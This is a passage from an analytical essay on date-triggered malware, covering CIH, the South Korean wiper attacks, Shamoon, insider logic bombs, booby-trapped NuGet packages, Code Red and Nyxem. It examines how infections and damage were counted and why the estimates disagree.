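Following a fixed group of computers would have given better evidence. It would have shown how many carried Michelangelo in January, how many of those the owners cleaned, and how many of the rest lost data. AT&T published only the last of these numbers. Losses on 6 March 1993 would also be informative, because Virus Bulletin had warned that any surviving copies would trigger again that day, presumably with much less publicity.

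Charles Rutstein of the National Computer Security Association called Michelangelo "overhyped, without question", but argued that saving one critical machine in a hospital would justify the hype. White and colleagues thought people had spent vast sums of money and time on a much smaller threat than they had been led to expect.

### Datacrime and Hare

Rosenberger noted that the media had made a similar fuss about Friday the 13th in October 1989. Jerusalem was set to trigger that day, but much of the alarm concerned Datacrime, a virus set to start formatting hard disks in the middle of that month. Datacrime seems to have done little damage. In 1996 the Hare virus spread from New Zealand to several continents, set to erase hard disks on 22 August and 22 September. A newspaper headline on 22 August carried a forecast that a "handful" of computers were threatened. The evidence on Datacrime and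 Hare is too thin to show whether warnings or poor spread kept the losses down.

### CIH: ten months' notice

Chen Ing-hau wrote CIH in 1998 while he was a student at Tatung University in Taiwan. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chernobyl virus turned 27 today, and it could brick your PC* (2026), he claimed that he wanted to challenge antivirus vendors who overstated what their products could detect. The virus split its roughly one kilobyte of code among unused gaps inside Windows program files, so infected files stayed the same size and passed the size checks that many antivirus tools relied on. Users could not notice CIH by the growth of infected files, as they could with Jerusalem.

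CIH spread in the summer of 1998 through pirated software, but some legitimate suppliers also distributed it. Yamaha released an infected update for one of its CD recorders. In March 1999, IBM shipped a batch of Aptiva home PCs infected with CIH. Buyers had only about a month before the main trigger date, although an up-to-date scanner could have found the virus.

Analysts had been examining CIH since June 1998, ten months before its trigger date of 26 April 1999. This time, the forecasts were too low. *Hi-tech virus hits Asia* (Allbritton, 1999) reported that several experts had said beforehand that they did not expect the virus to cause much trouble. Earlier false alarms may have made them wary of predicting damage, or they may have been thinking mainly of customers who already used virus scanners.

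On the trigger date, CIH ran two payloads. One overwrote the first megabyte of the hard disk with zeros, including the partition table, which records how the disk is divided. That is only about one part in 4,000 of a 4-gigabyte disk, so most of the user's files were still there, but the computer could no longer find them. An owner without a backup would probably treat them as lost, though a specialist might recover them.

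The second payload wrote junk to the BIOS chip. Where it succeeded, the PC could not start until someone replaced the chip. It worked mainly on machines with certain Intel chipsets and unprotected BIOS memory, so on many computers only the first payload worked. A count of "damaged" computers could therefore include both those that needed new hardware and those that only needed their data restored from a backup.

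### Counting CIH's victims

The first reports of damage on Monday, 26 April 1999, came from Asia. In Turkey the virus erased computers at a military academy in Ankara, crashed machines at the state broadcaster and infected computers at Izmir's airport, according to a local newspaper quoted in CBS News' *Chernobyl Virus Infects Asia*. In South Korea the antivirus firm Ahn's Laboratory took 2,500 calls in two days, about six times its usual number. The table gives the national figures from that week.

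| Country | Lower or only figure | Higher figure |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | about 300,000, or nearly 4% of computers (government) | up to 15% of computers (industry officials) |
| Turkey | 300,000 | |
| China | 7,600 (state media) | 100,000 (head of an antivirus company) |
| United States | 70 by midday on Monday (a response team) | about 10,000 (a later industry estimate) |
| India | at least 10,000 owners | |
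| Bangladesh | at least 10,000 | |
| Norway | about 2,000 | |

If 300,000 was 4 per cent of South Korea's computers, then 15 per cent was about 1.1 million. The table adds up to about 640,000 computers with the lower figures and the later American estimate in place of the Monday count. With the higher figures, it adds up to nearly 1.6 million. Each of the three higher figures came from someone in industry, as McAfee's did in 1992. They could still be right, since antivirus firms also heard from victims who never reported to a government.

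The reports were just as loose in their definitions. CBS News and the Los Angeles Times' *‘Chernobyl’ Virus Damages Computers* said Turkey and South Korea each reported 300,000 computers "damaged", while Allbritton said "infected". A computer that carried the virus but was switched off on the Monday would count as infected, not damaged. The two countries' identical round figures also suggest estimates rather than counts.

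### Why Turkey and South Korea suffered more

Comparing 300,000 computers in South Korea with 70 in the United States is misleading because the American count was taken before the trigger date was over. The response team at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh knew of 70 infections by midday on the Monday, when many Americans with a PC at home had yet to switch it on. In Seoul it was already one o'clock on Tuesday morning, and the trigger date had passed. Roger Thompson of the International Computer Security Association later estimated that CIH had affected some 10,000 of 50 million American computers. That is 0.02 per cent, compared with nearly 4 per cent in South Korea by the government's estimate. This difference of about 200-fold still needs an explanation.

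Most people at the time attributed the difference in damage between countries to precautions. CBS News reported that antivirus programs could already counter the virus and that most American users appeared prepared. In Turkey, an electronics engineer said that "nobody took any notice" of the warnings. South Korea's vice-minister for information and communications admitted that "we have been careless" and called for a better alert system. These judgements were made within two days of the damage, and nobody quoted in the reports had compared how many PCs in each country ran an up-to-date virus scanner.

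The other usual explanation is pirated software. CIH did spread through pirated copies, so a country where people used more of them would have received more infected programs. Piracy might also have gone with lower scanner use, if people who didn't pay for other software didn't pay for antivirus updates either. Both explanations could then be true, and they would be very hard to separate using national totals.

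Differences within one country are more informative, because the language, the news coverage and the date are the same for everyone. Allbritton reported that CIH affected home users in the United States but caused few problems on corporate computers. This fits the scanner explanation, since companies were more likely to install antivirus software centrally. But companies were probably also less likely to use pirated programs, which could explain the same difference. A survey of damaged and undamaged PCs in one city could have distinguished the two explanations by recording each PC's scanner and the source of its software.

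### The cost of CIH

The cost estimates are less reliable than the counts of computers. Industry officials in South Korea put the country's losses at up to $250 million. Linux Today's *Chernobyl virus wipes out Windows computers worldwide* quotes the *Washington Post*'s estimate of more than 600,000 computers hit and hundreds of millions of dollars in damage, including lost business. Tom's Hardware puts the worldwide cost at $40 million, less than a sixth of the upper figure for South Korea alone. Totals of $1 billion also circulate, without a clear origin.

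The lowest and highest totals may be the same number in different currencies. A billion Taiwan dollars was worth roughly 30 million US dollars in 1999, so someone who dropped the word "Taiwan" could have turned the small estimate into the large one. This is a guess, but a 25-fold disagreement about a single event suggests a mistake of that kind.

The estimated cost per machine varies just as much. If $250 million covers 300,000 South Korean computers, each cost about $830, but if it covers 15 per cent of the country's computers, each cost about $220. Either is possible for a PC that needs a repair and whose owner loses some work. The global estimate of $40 million for 600,000 computers gives only $67 each, which would hardly cover a technician's visit. Taiwanese prosecutors could not charge Chen at the time because no victim had brought the lawsuit that local law required, so no one had to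 prove a loss at trial.

Tom's Hardware also repeats a widespread claim that CIH infected around 60 million computers, again without naming a source. That is more than Thompson's figure for every computer in the United States. If 60 million computers had carried the virus on 26 April 1999 and it damaged about 600,000, then 99 per cent of them escaped damage, even though it was a working Monday and the payload needed only the right date and an ordinary Windows 95 or 98 PC. Variants with other trigger dates could account for some of those, and the claim might cover every infection over several years. But until someone traces the figure to a count, it should not be used to estimate how many carriers survive to a trigger date.

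## Case reports of planted and targeted time bombs: South Korea, Saudi Aramco, insiders and software packages

The people who wrote Jerusalem, Michelangelo and CIH had little control over where their code ended up. Users carried it from machine to machine, and the delay before the trigger date gave it time to spread. Other attackers put the code where they want it by breaking into a company's network, using their own access as employees, or offering developers a software package that looks useful. They don't need to wait for the code to spread slowly, so the date serves other purposes. It can make computers that received the code at different hours fail at the same minute, or separate the attacker from the damage by weeks or years.

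Targeting also changes the value of *a* in the formula for harm. Michelangelo probably reached well under 1 per cent of PCs. An intruder who controls the server that installs a company's software can reach most of that company's computers in an afternoon, so *a* is close to one inside the company and zero almost everywhere else.

### South Korea, 20 March 2013

At about 14:00 on a Wednesday, computers at three South Korean broadcasters (KBS, MBC and YTN) and several banks crashed and would not restart. DefenceTalk names the banks as Shinhan, NongHyup and Jeju. Dell SecureWorks' list adds Woori Bank and two firms connected with NongHyup and Shinhan.

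Yang's *Z:\Make Troy\, Not War* (2014) breaks down the damage by organisation. The attack affected 5,000 employees' computers at KBS, 800 at MBC and 500 at YTN. At NongHyup, it affected 30 branches, a tenth of the employees' computers and half of the cash machines. At Shinhan, it affected 57 branches but only six database servers, so counting every machine equally can be misleading.

The attack hampered the banks for two to five days, according to CBS News' *South Korea says North Korea behind computer crash in March*. Staff at the broadcasters could not log on to their news systems for several days, but the stations stayed on air. A financial regulator said the attack had not compromised any bank records or personal data.

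The reported number of affected machines rose during the investigation. Six days after the attack, Global Voices' *South Koreans Blast Authorities Over Hack Attack Handling* (2013) put it at 32,000. On 10 April, Xinhua's *ROK confirms DPRK behind March 20 cyber attack* (2013) gave a figure of about 48,700 PCs and servers. DefenceTalk attributes the same figure to the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA) and says the total includes cash machines.

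It is less clear which machines the official figure includes. DefenceTalk says "damaged", but Kim (2013), in *Pyongyang responsible for recent hacking attacks*, says that around 48,000 machines were "infected or damaged", which would include a PC that received the wiper but was switched off before 14:00. Yang's figures for the broadcasters total only 6,300, so more than 42,000 of the machines must have been at the banks and their affiliates. His figures for the banks can't confirm this, because they are percentages and numbers of branches.

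*Tracing the Lineage of DarkSeoul* (Martin, 2015) reports that a group calling itself the NewRomanic Cyber Army Team claimed to have destroyed more than 180,000 PCs. Official counts are all far lower. Martin thinks the group was probably invented to mislead investigators.

### How the wiper reached so many computers

Large offices usually have a central server that installs updates on every PC. The attackers took over several of these servers. According to Martin, they used stolen credentials to log in to update-management software from AhnLab, a South Korean antivirus firm. The servers could then install the wiper with full system rights, without any employee clicking on anything.

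Yang lists an AhnLab management product at Shinhan, NongHyup and MBC, and one from the rival firm Hauri at KBS and YTN. The attackers had therefore studied at least two of these products. Dell SecureWorks found that their wipers also tried to shut down both firms' antivirus programs before overwriting the disks. One installer searched PCs for saved administrator passwords and used them to wipe Unix servers, which may explain the loss of Shinhan's databases.

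Martin points out that most administrators filter routine update traffic out of their logs because there is so much of it. The same wiper would have been easier to notice if it had arrived from an unknown address.

With this much control, the attackers could have ordered the wipe by hand, but a timer could make the machines fail together. The victims ran separate networks, and PCs don't all collect updates at the same moment, so orders sent by hand would probably have produced failures spread over an hour or more. In the timeline that Dell SecureWorks reproduces, companies noticed trouble at 14:15 and the government raised its alert level at 15:00, so a bank not due to fail until 15:30 might have had time to disconnect its update server.

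### Nine months of access, perhaps a day of dormancy

South Korean officials said the attackers had prepared for at least eight months. That period refers to the intrusion, and the wiper was probably dormant for a much shorter time.

Kim reports that six computers in North Korea connected to the victims' computers more than 1,590 times from 28 June 2012 and took information from them. The connections began 265 days before the attack and averaged about six a day. Researchers at the antivirus company McAfee traced the wider spying campaign back to 2009, according to SecurityWeek. The intruders were active throughout, so this was not dormancy in the sense of a logic bomb.

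Kim also says the attackers planted malicious programs around February 2013. These may have been remote-access tools, which let an intruder explore a network and collect passwords. HumanIPO's *McAfee says South Korea cyberattack part of a 4 year spying campaign* quotes McAfee's finding that such a tool was compiled on 26 January and a disk-wiping component on 31 January.

The January wiper is weak evidence of long dormancy. Yang gives the same date for the wiper inside one of the installers, and Dell SecureWorks found that this wiper did not check the time, so it would have wiped disks whenever someone ran it. Yang dates the installers, and an update package altered to distribute a wiper, to 19 and 20 March. If those dates are genuine, the timed wipers waited between a few minutes and a day and a half.

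Dark Reading's *South Korea Attackers Set Time Bomb For Data-Destroying Malware* (2013) reports that Trend Micro, another security firm, saw a phishing email on 19 March, which fits the same timetable. The email was disguised as a message from a bank and carried a program that downloads other malware.

Defenders had nine months to notice an odd log-in, but only hours to find the date-triggered wiper. Martin concludes that the victims' malware defences caught none of the installers, remote-access tools or wipers. He considers the failure to monitor accounts more basic, because defenders could have detected the attackers without knowing anything about their code, by noticing an administrator's log-in from an unfamiliar address or outside working hours.

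### Who did it

Officials at first said that the attack came from an internet address in China. Global Voices reports that they later found the address belonged to the internal network of one of the banks.

On 10 April a joint team of government and civilian experts blamed the attack on the Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's military intelligence agency. According to CBS News, the team traced 13 of the internet addresses used in the attack to North Korea and had seen 30 of the 76 malicious programs in earlier attacks it attributed to the North. Daily NK, a news site that the same attackers apparently hit on 26 March, reports that 22 of the 49 routes into the networks were addresses that North Korea had used since 2009. North Korea denied responsibility.

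The reused programs and routes link the attack to earlier ones, but they point to North Korea only if the earlier attributions were right. The 13 addresses are more direct evidence. McAfee also compared the code and tied the wipers to the long campaign of spying for information on the US military in South Korea. HumanIPO noted that this did not settle who was behind it.

### The attacks of July 2009, March 2011 and June 2013

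In July 2009 thousands of infected PCs flooded South Korean and American websites with traffic, and some of them then destroyed the data on their own hard disks. According to a tutorial from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, 2011), waves of traffic began at 18:00 on 7, 8 and 9 July, and the destruction began on the morning of 10 July.

The ITU's total of 115,044 infected computers is the sum of the three waves (26,209 + 47,123 + 41,712), so the ITU counted a PC that took part in all three waves three times. It counted each attacked site only once, which gives 36 victims, although the waves hit 26, 16 and 7 sites, or 49 in all. McAfee's *Ten Days of Rain* (2011) puts the number of infected machines at more than 150,000, so the true number could be lower or higher than the ITU's total.

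The attack traffic revealed the malware before it wiped any disks. AhnLab released its first removal tool at 13:29 on 8 July, 18 hours after the attack began, according to its report *The 7.7 DDoS Attack (2009)* (2025). The disks were due to be wiped almost two days later. Users installed 2.58 million removal tools, or 22 for each infected computer by the ITU's count, so most of the tools must have had nothing to remove. McAfee found that infected PCs received the destructive components in an update on 10 July, the day the wiping was due, so PCs cleaned before then never had the payload.

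The attack of March 2011 followed the same pattern, but with a more elaborate timer. The malware recorded when it had arrived on a PC and how many days remained before it would destroy the data, up to a limit of ten. A second file from the attackers' servers could add days, or set the number to zero and start the destruction at once. The trigger was therefore a delay from installation that the attackers could change remotely, not a date trigger in the strict sense. Turning the PC's clock back was also risky, because McAfee found that the malware would destroy the data immediately if the clock showed a time before the malware's arrival.

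KISA expected the infected PCs to destroy their disks after four to seven days. Kim (2011), in *Infected PCs begin to crash*, reports that owners found their data gone on Saturday 5 March, the day after the traffic began. One owner said KISA had refused to take her case because the destruction was not due yet. Analysts may have read the stored delay correctly, but the forecast was probably wrong because the attackers could still change the delay remotely, which Michelangelo's author could not do.

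By the Sunday, officials knew of 62 destroyed disks among about 34,000 infected computers, or one in 550, according to Yonhap News' *Zombie computers in DDoS attack begin to destroy own hard drives* (2011). That count includes only what owners had reported in the first two days, and disks could still be destroyed for more than a week afterwards. Officials credited antivirus programs and public alerts with limiting the effect on the websites. AhnLab had early warning this time, because its automated system flagged a suspicious file on 3 March, the day before the attack, according to AhnLab's *The 3.4 DDoS Attack (2011)* (2025).

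The attack of 25 June 2013 fell on the anniversary of the start of the Korean War, and investigators again blamed North Korea after analysing 82 malicious programs. The anniversary shows that the attackers chose the day, but not that they stored it in the code, because they could have launched the attack manually that morning.

### Saudi Aramco, 15 August 2012

Seven months before the South Korean attack, a wiper called Shamoon struck Saudi Aramco, the state oil company. The code contained a date and time, 11:08 local time on 15 August 2012. It overwrote files with part of a picture of a burning American flag. Aramco said the attack affected about 30,000 workstations. Oil production, which ran on separate systems, continued, and the company said on 26 August that it had restored its main internal services.

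The date fell shortly before a religious holiday, when many employees were away, whereas the South Korean wipers fired on an ordinary working afternoon. More PCs are switched on during a working day, which raises *r*, but more people are also there to pull out cables. Which effect matters more depends on whether the company leaves its computers running when employees are away. As in South Korea, most employees first learned of the wiper from the damage it did.

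### Insiders

An employee with administrator's rights can plant a logic bomb without breaking in, but he still needs to avoid suspicion. Setting the bomb to go off after his last day at work seems to be one way to do that.

Timothy Lloyd ran the computer network at Omega Engineering, a New Jersey maker of measuring instruments, until the company dismissed him on 10 July 1996. When its main file server started up on 31 July, it deleted the programs that ran the factory's machines. The backup tapes were missing, which added to losses that Omega put at more than $10 million. The deleted commands that investigators recovered from the disk included the date 30 July.

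Roger Duronio, a systems administrator at the brokerage UBS PaineWebber, resigned in February 2002 after a dispute about his bonus. On Monday 4 March, his code deleted files on more than 1,000 of the firm's computers, and UBS spent over $3 million on repairs. Duronio had also bought options that would pay out if the parent company's share price fell, but it did not fall as he had hoped. A date trigger suits this kind of scheme well because the investor has to know when the bad news will come.

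The mortgage company Fannie Mae found its time bomb before it went off. Rajendrasinh Makwana, a contractor who looked after Unix servers, lost his job on 24 October 2008. Before his access ended, he added a script designed to wipe about 4,000 servers on 31 January 2009. He put it inside a legitimate script that ran every morning, below a page of blank lines, where anyone who stopped reading at the gap would have missed it. Another engineer came across it five days after his dismissal, 94 days before the trigger date.

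Juries convicted all three men, so the delay did little to protect them. The delay gave Fannie Mae time to find the code, and Lloyd and Duronio remained obvious suspects because each had left on bad terms within weeks of the damage.

Davis Lu's code instead checked whether his account was still enabled. An employee who expects to be dismissed but doesn't know when can't choose a safe date, because the code might run while he still works there or sit for months where his successor could find it. An account check triggers the code when he is dismissed, whenever that is, but it leaves no delay between the dismissal and the damage.

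### Nine packages on NuGet

The NuGet packages that Pandya found were aimed more narrowly than a virus but less narrowly than a targeted attack. Their author chose the kind of victim, developers who work with databases or industrial controllers, but had to wait for them to install the packages. The code doesn't show why the author wanted the damage to happen in 2027 and 2028.

Someone published twelve packages from the account shanhai666 in 2023 and 2024. Three were harmless and presumably served to build a reputation. The nine harmful ones gave different author names in their descriptions. Pandya thinks this was meant to mislead systems that look for several suspicious packages by one author.

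The insiders in the earlier cases put a few weeks at most between themselves and the trigger, but the database packages were set to stay dormant for years. A package installed in mid-2024 would have run for about three years before the August 2027 trigger, or more than four before the one in November 2028. Pandya argues that by then many of the developers who installed the packages will have changed jobs, and their former employers will struggle to find out who added them and when.

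Sharp7Extend, the package for industrial controllers, needed no trigger date. It imitated the name of a respected package, Sharp7, and included all of Sharp7's real code. It shut programs down at random and could also make commands to the machinery fail without reporting an error. These failures began 30 to 90 minutes after the program started, late enough for a quick test to miss them. From then on, about four commands in five never reached the controller.

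The random shutdown would often have ended the program before the silent failures began. It had a 19 per cent chance of doing so each time an operation called the shutdown code. At Pandya's example rate of ten operations a minute, the program would run 300 operations in the first half hour, and its chance of surviving them all is effectively zero. Each restart also resets the delay of 30 to 90 minutes before the silent failures begin. They could therefore appear only in programs that rarely called the shutdown code, for instance because they connected to the controller once and stayed connected.

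The nine packages were downloaded 9,488 times in total, an average of about 1,050 each, but the number of infected computers could be lower or higher. It could be lower because a company's build server may download the same package each time it assembles a program, mirrors and security firms download packages without using them, and a developer may try a package and discard it. But a developer who downloads a package once and builds it into a product can deliver it to hundreds of customers, which would make the number higher. Only a search of finished programs would show which effect is larger.

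Socket, the security company where Pandya works, sells an automated scanner for such packages, and the scanner flagged Sharp7Extend. The company reported all nine packages to NuGet on 5 November 2025 and published its findings the next day, while they were still available on NuGet. Removing the packages stops new downloads, but owners of programs that already contain the code have to find and replace it before the trigger date.

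### How the bombs came to light

The time between planting and firing varied from hours to years, and so did the means of discovery.

| Case | Wait before the trigger | What exposed the code |
|---|---|---|
| Omega Engineering, 1996 | at least 3 weeks | the damage |
| UBS PaineWebber, 2002 | at least 10 days | the damage |
| Fannie Mae, 2008 | 99 days planned | an engineer reading a script |
| South Korea, July 2009 | payload arrived on the day | the traffic, before the wiping |
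| South Korea, March 2011 | up to 10 days, adjustable | automated detection, a day before the traffic |
| Saudi Aramco, 2012 | unknown | the damage |
| South Korea, March 2013 | probably about a day or less | the damage |
| NuGet database packages | about 3 to 5 years | automated scanning and code analysis |

Bombs with long delays were found before they triggered more often than bombs with short ones, as we would expect if each extra day gives someone another chance to look. But eight cases are far too few to establish this, and the cases also differed in who could inspect the code. Any security firm can scan NuGet packages because they are public, whereas only Fannie Mae's own staff could read its scripts.

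The detection rate for time bombs can't be calculated from public cases alone, because it depends on how many bombs were planted in total, including those that were never made public. Suppose that employees plant 100 time bombs and their employers find 80 before the date. Most companies would prefer to remove the code and say nothing, so perhaps 2 of the 80 become public. The other 20 fire, and 10 of those end in court. Of the 12 public cases, 2 were found in time, which gives a detection rate of 17 per cent when the real rate is 80 per cent.

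Reports of software packages have the opposite bias. A security company has good reason to publicise a bomb that it finds before the date, but no report includes a package set for 2030 that every scanner has missed. The nine NuGet packages make scanning look completely successful, but we would have the same evidence if scanners had missed ninety others.

The official South Korean totals count only machines that the 2013 attack reached, so they leave out any successful defences. A bank that had blocked the wiper on 19 March, for example, would not appear in them. The day after the attack, Jim Jaeger of the security firm General Dynamics Fidelis told Dark Reading that he suspected there had been other targets, and wondered whether some companies had foiled the attack.

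The case reports also leave out false alarms. AhnLab mentions the one suspicious file from 3 March 2011 that turned out to matter, but not how many harmless files its system flagged that week.

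## Network counts of date-triggered worms: Code Red, Nyxem and Conficker

Researchers can detect some worms even on machines where the payload never does any damage, because each infected machine sends out traffic that they can record.

### Two ways to count carriers

A network telescope is a block of internet addresses that no computer uses. Nobody has a good reason to contact them, so much of the traffic they receive comes from machines trying addresses at random, as many worms do to find new victims. *Addressing the Threat of Internet Worms* (Paxson, 2005) reports that a telescope at the University of California, San Diego covered 1/256 of all internet addresses and one at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory covered 1/32,768.

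A larger telescope detects a new infection sooner. A machine infected with Code Red probed about 11 random addresses a second, so on average it would hit the San Diego telescope every 23 seconds and the smaller Berkeley one every 50 minutes. In a fast outbreak, the smaller telescope's count of infected addresses lags well behind the true number.

The other method counts infected machines using the log of a server they contact. The log can cover machines anywhere in the world, but it also includes curious visitors and anyone trying to distort the count. It misses infected machines whose firewall blocks the connection.

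Both methods record internet addresses, which do not correspond exactly to computers. Many providers give a customer a new address at each connection, so one computer can be counted several times. An office may put hundreds of computers behind one shared address, so they appear as one. If researchers count requests instead of addresses, repeat visits also inflate the total.

These errors can be large. Moore, Shannon and Brown (2002) reported in *Code-Red* that a network telescope run by CAIDA, an internet measurement group in San Diego, received Code Red traffic from two million addresses between 2 and 16 August 2001, but from no more than 143,000 in any ten minutes. The smaller figure leaves out machines that were switched off at the time. But in many small blocks of addresses, the total over the fortnight was up to fifteen times the number active at once, so machines changing addresses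 must account for much of the gap. Moore and colleagues concluded that address counts are unreliable over periods longer than 24 hours.

Processing mistakes can matter as much. On 19 July 2001, Paxson (2001) told a security mailing list that he had seen 1.17 million infected machines that day, then corrected the figure to 293,000.

### Code Red reaches its first date

The first version of Code Red spread slowly because every copy worked through the same lists of supposedly random addresses. Eichman (2001), who monitored one American network, recorded attempts from 8,247 addresses in all of 18 July. A corrected version appeared the next day, and he recorded attempts from 115,124 addresses in one hour.

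Moore and colleagues counted more than 359,000 infected addresses in under 14 hours, with over 2,000 new ones a minute at the peak. They counted an address only if it had sent at least two connection requests to nonexistent machines, which helped exclude traffic with forged sender addresses.

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, described the growth with the logistic equation used for epidemics:

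dp/dt = K × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the share of vulnerable servers already infected, and K is the number of new servers each infected server infects per hour at the start. The July data fitted a K of about 1.8, so the number of infected servers doubled every 23 minutes until few vulnerable servers were left to infect.

Code Red was due to stop spreading and start flooding the White House website at 00:00 UTC on 20 July. Most of the infected machines stopped spreading it in the hour before. Langdon (2001) reported that attacks on his network had dropped to practically zero by 01:00. Nearly all of the several hundred thousand infected machines therefore had their clocks set to the right day.

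The flood failed because the White House moved its site to another numerical address. Moore and Shannon (2001) explain in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)* that the worm stored the old address instead of the site's name, and checked that a web server was answering there before it attacked. In the formula for harm, the move made *f*, the chance that the payload fires, almost zero.

Code Red was still expensive in ways the formula leaves out. Its attempts to spread crashed some printers and routers, and Moore and colleagues cite an estimate that recovery from Code Red and a later worm, Code Red II, cost $2.6 billion.

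### Wrong clocks and the return on 1 August

After 27 July, infected machines with the right date were supposed to do nothing for the rest of the month. Analysts disagreed about what would happen next. Some thought existing copies would sleep until someone restarted the machine, which would erase them because the worm existed only in memory. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC, 2001) expected a new outbreak on 1 August because some infected machines had the wrong date. In an email discussion on 31 July, Bellovin (2001) called that "less plausible". His correspondent thought the danger lay in new copies of the worm, but Bellovin replied that this danger was not specific to 1 August.

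The only figure for machines with wrong clocks is second-hand. Gibson (2001), in *The Register, Vmyths & My Code Red Advisory*, quoted an email from Marc Maiffret of eEye, the security firm that first analyzed the worm. Maiffret had seen logs of about 2,000 machines that were still trying to infect others in late July. Most of their targets had the right date, so the new copies went dormant immediately. Gibson argued that a single machine with a wrong clock could restart the worm once the other machines' clocks reached August 1.

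The worm did return on 1 August, and CAIDA counted about 275,000 infected addresses by the end of the day. Staniford and colleagues state as fact that inaccurate clocks had kept it alive. The timing of the outbreak allows a rough check. New infections peaked at around 15:00 UTC, and Staniford and colleagues estimated K at 0.7 that day. At that rate, if 2,000 machines had all been spreading the worm effectively from midnight, the logistic equation puts the peak at about 07:00. A peak at 15:00 implies only about eight machines at midnight. CAIDA's count of 29,710 new infections in the busiest hour implies a lower K of 0.43 and about 400 machines at midnight.

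So the outbreak probably began from fewer than 2,000 machines that were effectively spreading the worm. Some of Maiffret's machines may have been running the first version, which kept trying the same addresses, and owners may have restarted others before the month ended. The calculation supports Gibson's point that very few machines were needed, but it doesn't show whether the outbreak came from machines with wrong clocks or from copies that someone released by hand. Wrong clocks are the more likely explanation, since both eEye and CERT/CC had already found such machines spreading the worm.

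### How often computers have the wrong date

Maiffret's 2,000 machines were about 0.6 per cent of the 359,000 that CAIDA had counted. Huston's *Is the Internet Running Late?* gives a similar figure for 2018. Huston used scripts in online advertisements to collect about 200 million clock readings from visitors' devices. Of these, 98.27 per cent were within an hour of the correct time. About 0.15 per cent were at least a day ahead, mostly by a whole number of days, which suggests that the clocks ran properly but somebody had set the wrong date. Slow clocks with large errors seem to have been about twice as common, so perhaps half a per cent of devices were wrong by a day or more in either direction.

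The close agreement is partly luck. Huston measured web browsers 17 years later, and a machine with a wrong clock kept spreading Code Red only if the clock showed a date from the 1st to the 19th of the month. Maiffret's logs may also have missed some of these machines.

Small errors are much more common. Buchholz and Tjaden (2007) sampled over 8,000 web servers for more than six months and found that only about 74 per cent had clocks within ten seconds of the correct time. An error of a few minutes would spread out a simultaneous attack like the one in South Korea, but it would hardly affect a virus that triggers at any time on 6 March.

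For a trigger that needs only the right day, clock errors reduce *r* by about half a per cent. Switched-off computers reduce it much more. In August 2001 the number of active Code Red machines rose sharply at about 8 a.m. local time and fell in the afternoon and evening. Moore and colleagues suspected that many were office PCs whose users did not know they were running a web server.

A small share of wrong clocks affects some programs much more than others. If half a per cent of the machines infected with Michelangelo had the wrong date, nearly all the others still triggered it on 6 March. Code Red needed only a few machines with wrong clocks to survive its dormant days and spread to hundreds of thousands of others.

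### Warnings and patches

Owners of infected servers were warned well before 1 August. Huger (2001), in *Code Red Worm, closing notes*, reports that by 22 July the security firm SecurityFocus had sent warnings covering 172,066 addresses, nearly half of CAIDA's count. Microsoft and several security organisations also published a joint alert that gave 31 July as the deadline for action.

Each day from 24 July to 28 August, CAIDA tested 10,000 addresses chosen at random from those infected on 19 July to see whether the servers had Microsoft's patch. In the last week of July, the patched share rose by an average of only 1.5 per cent a day. It was 32 per cent when the worm returned, then rose to 64 per cent. Apparently, more owners installed the patch in response to the outbreak than in response to the warnings.

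The patched share on 14 August was 60 per cent in the United States but only 20 per cent in South Korea and 13 per cent in China. This difference somewhat supports the view that poorer precautions contributed to CIH's heavy damage in South Korea two years earlier, although web server owners were not necessarily the people CIH had hit.

Other measurements of the second outbreak give conflicting estimates of how many machines were still vulnerable. The fall in K from 1.8 to 0.7 implies that less than 40 per cent of the original number remained, while CAIDA's survey implies 68 per cent and its count of 275,000 addresses implies 77 per cent. K depends on how many vulnerable machines are reachable at one time, so it also falls when internet providers block the worm's traffic. A count over a whole day includes machines that were never on at the same time. IT World Canada cited a total of almost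 150,000 from incident-tracking websites at about the time CAIDA's count reached 275,000. The websites' total may have been lower because they relied on smaller samples of addresses.

Staniford and colleagues found that Code Red returned each month, stronger each time. They could not establish why, but one possibility was that people were still installing copies of Windows 2000 with the vulnerable server included. Code Red II contained an instruction to stop permanently on 1 October 2001, and it disappeared from Paxson's traffic data on schedule. The date trigger cleared infected machines that publicity campaigns had failed to clear.

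### Nyxem: correcting a web counter

Nyxem, also known as Blackworm or the Kama Sutra worm, spread from mid-January 2006 as an email attachment. On the 3rd of each month, starting with 3 February, it replaced the contents of Word documents, spreadsheets and other common files with a short error message. F-Secure found that the overwriting began half an hour after the computer started.

A network telescope could not have detected Nyxem, because the worm emailed itself to addresses in the victim's files and copied itself to shared network drives. But each newly infected computer also requested a web page with a visit counter, presumably so the author could follow the spread. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks, reported a reading of around 630,000 and warned that it might be wrong.

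Moore and Shannon, in *The Nyxem Email Virus*, analysed the server's log up to 1 February, two days before the trigger date. Their final range was between 3.2 and 6.4 per cent of the entries, so the log must have held about 15 million. They removed four kinds of false visit:

- Requests from attack tools, which shared browser descriptions and started and stopped suddenly, made up 91.1 per cent of all entries.
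- Requests for other pages made up another 0.2 per cent.
- Visits that came through a link made up 8.9 per cent of what remained after the attack traffic. The virus did not follow links, but readers of news articles did.
- Visits from Macs, phones and other devices that Nyxem could not infect made up 0.03 per cent.

Shared and changing addresses were harder to correct for. For each remaining address, Moore and Shannon counted the different browser descriptions to get the minimum number of infected computers, and all the requests to get the maximum. Suppose an office behind one address sent 40 requests with 12 different descriptions. At least 12 computers were infected, because each description must come from a different computer. No more than 40 were infected, because each infected computer sent at least one request.

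The totals over all addresses were a minimum of 469,507 computers and a maximum of 946,835. In most of the worst-hit countries the maximum was less than twice the minimum, but in Saudi Arabia the minimum was 2,519 and the maximum 51,780, probably because a few shared addresses there carried the traffic of many users.

Neither figure is a strict limit. An uninfected Windows PC would count as infected if someone used it to view the counter once, and an infected PC that could not reach the page would not be counted. Moore and Shannon thought the true number was in the middle or upper part of the range.

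Computerwoche's *Kama Sutra infection rates over inflated* gives Sophos's estimate of 260,000 infections, lower than an early figure of two million. It also reports that infected machines contacted the page every hour. If so, the maximum could be much too high, since it counts each request as a separate computer. The minimum would be less affected, because repeated requests from the same browser do not raise it.

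### What Nyxem destroyed

Three days after the trigger date, F-Secure relayed a report from Quick Heal, an Indian antivirus company, that around 230 to 250 users had suffered real damage. Moore and Shannon put infections in India at between 151,341 and 273,013, more than in any other country. The reported victims amount to 0.08 to 0.17 per cent of the infected computers there.

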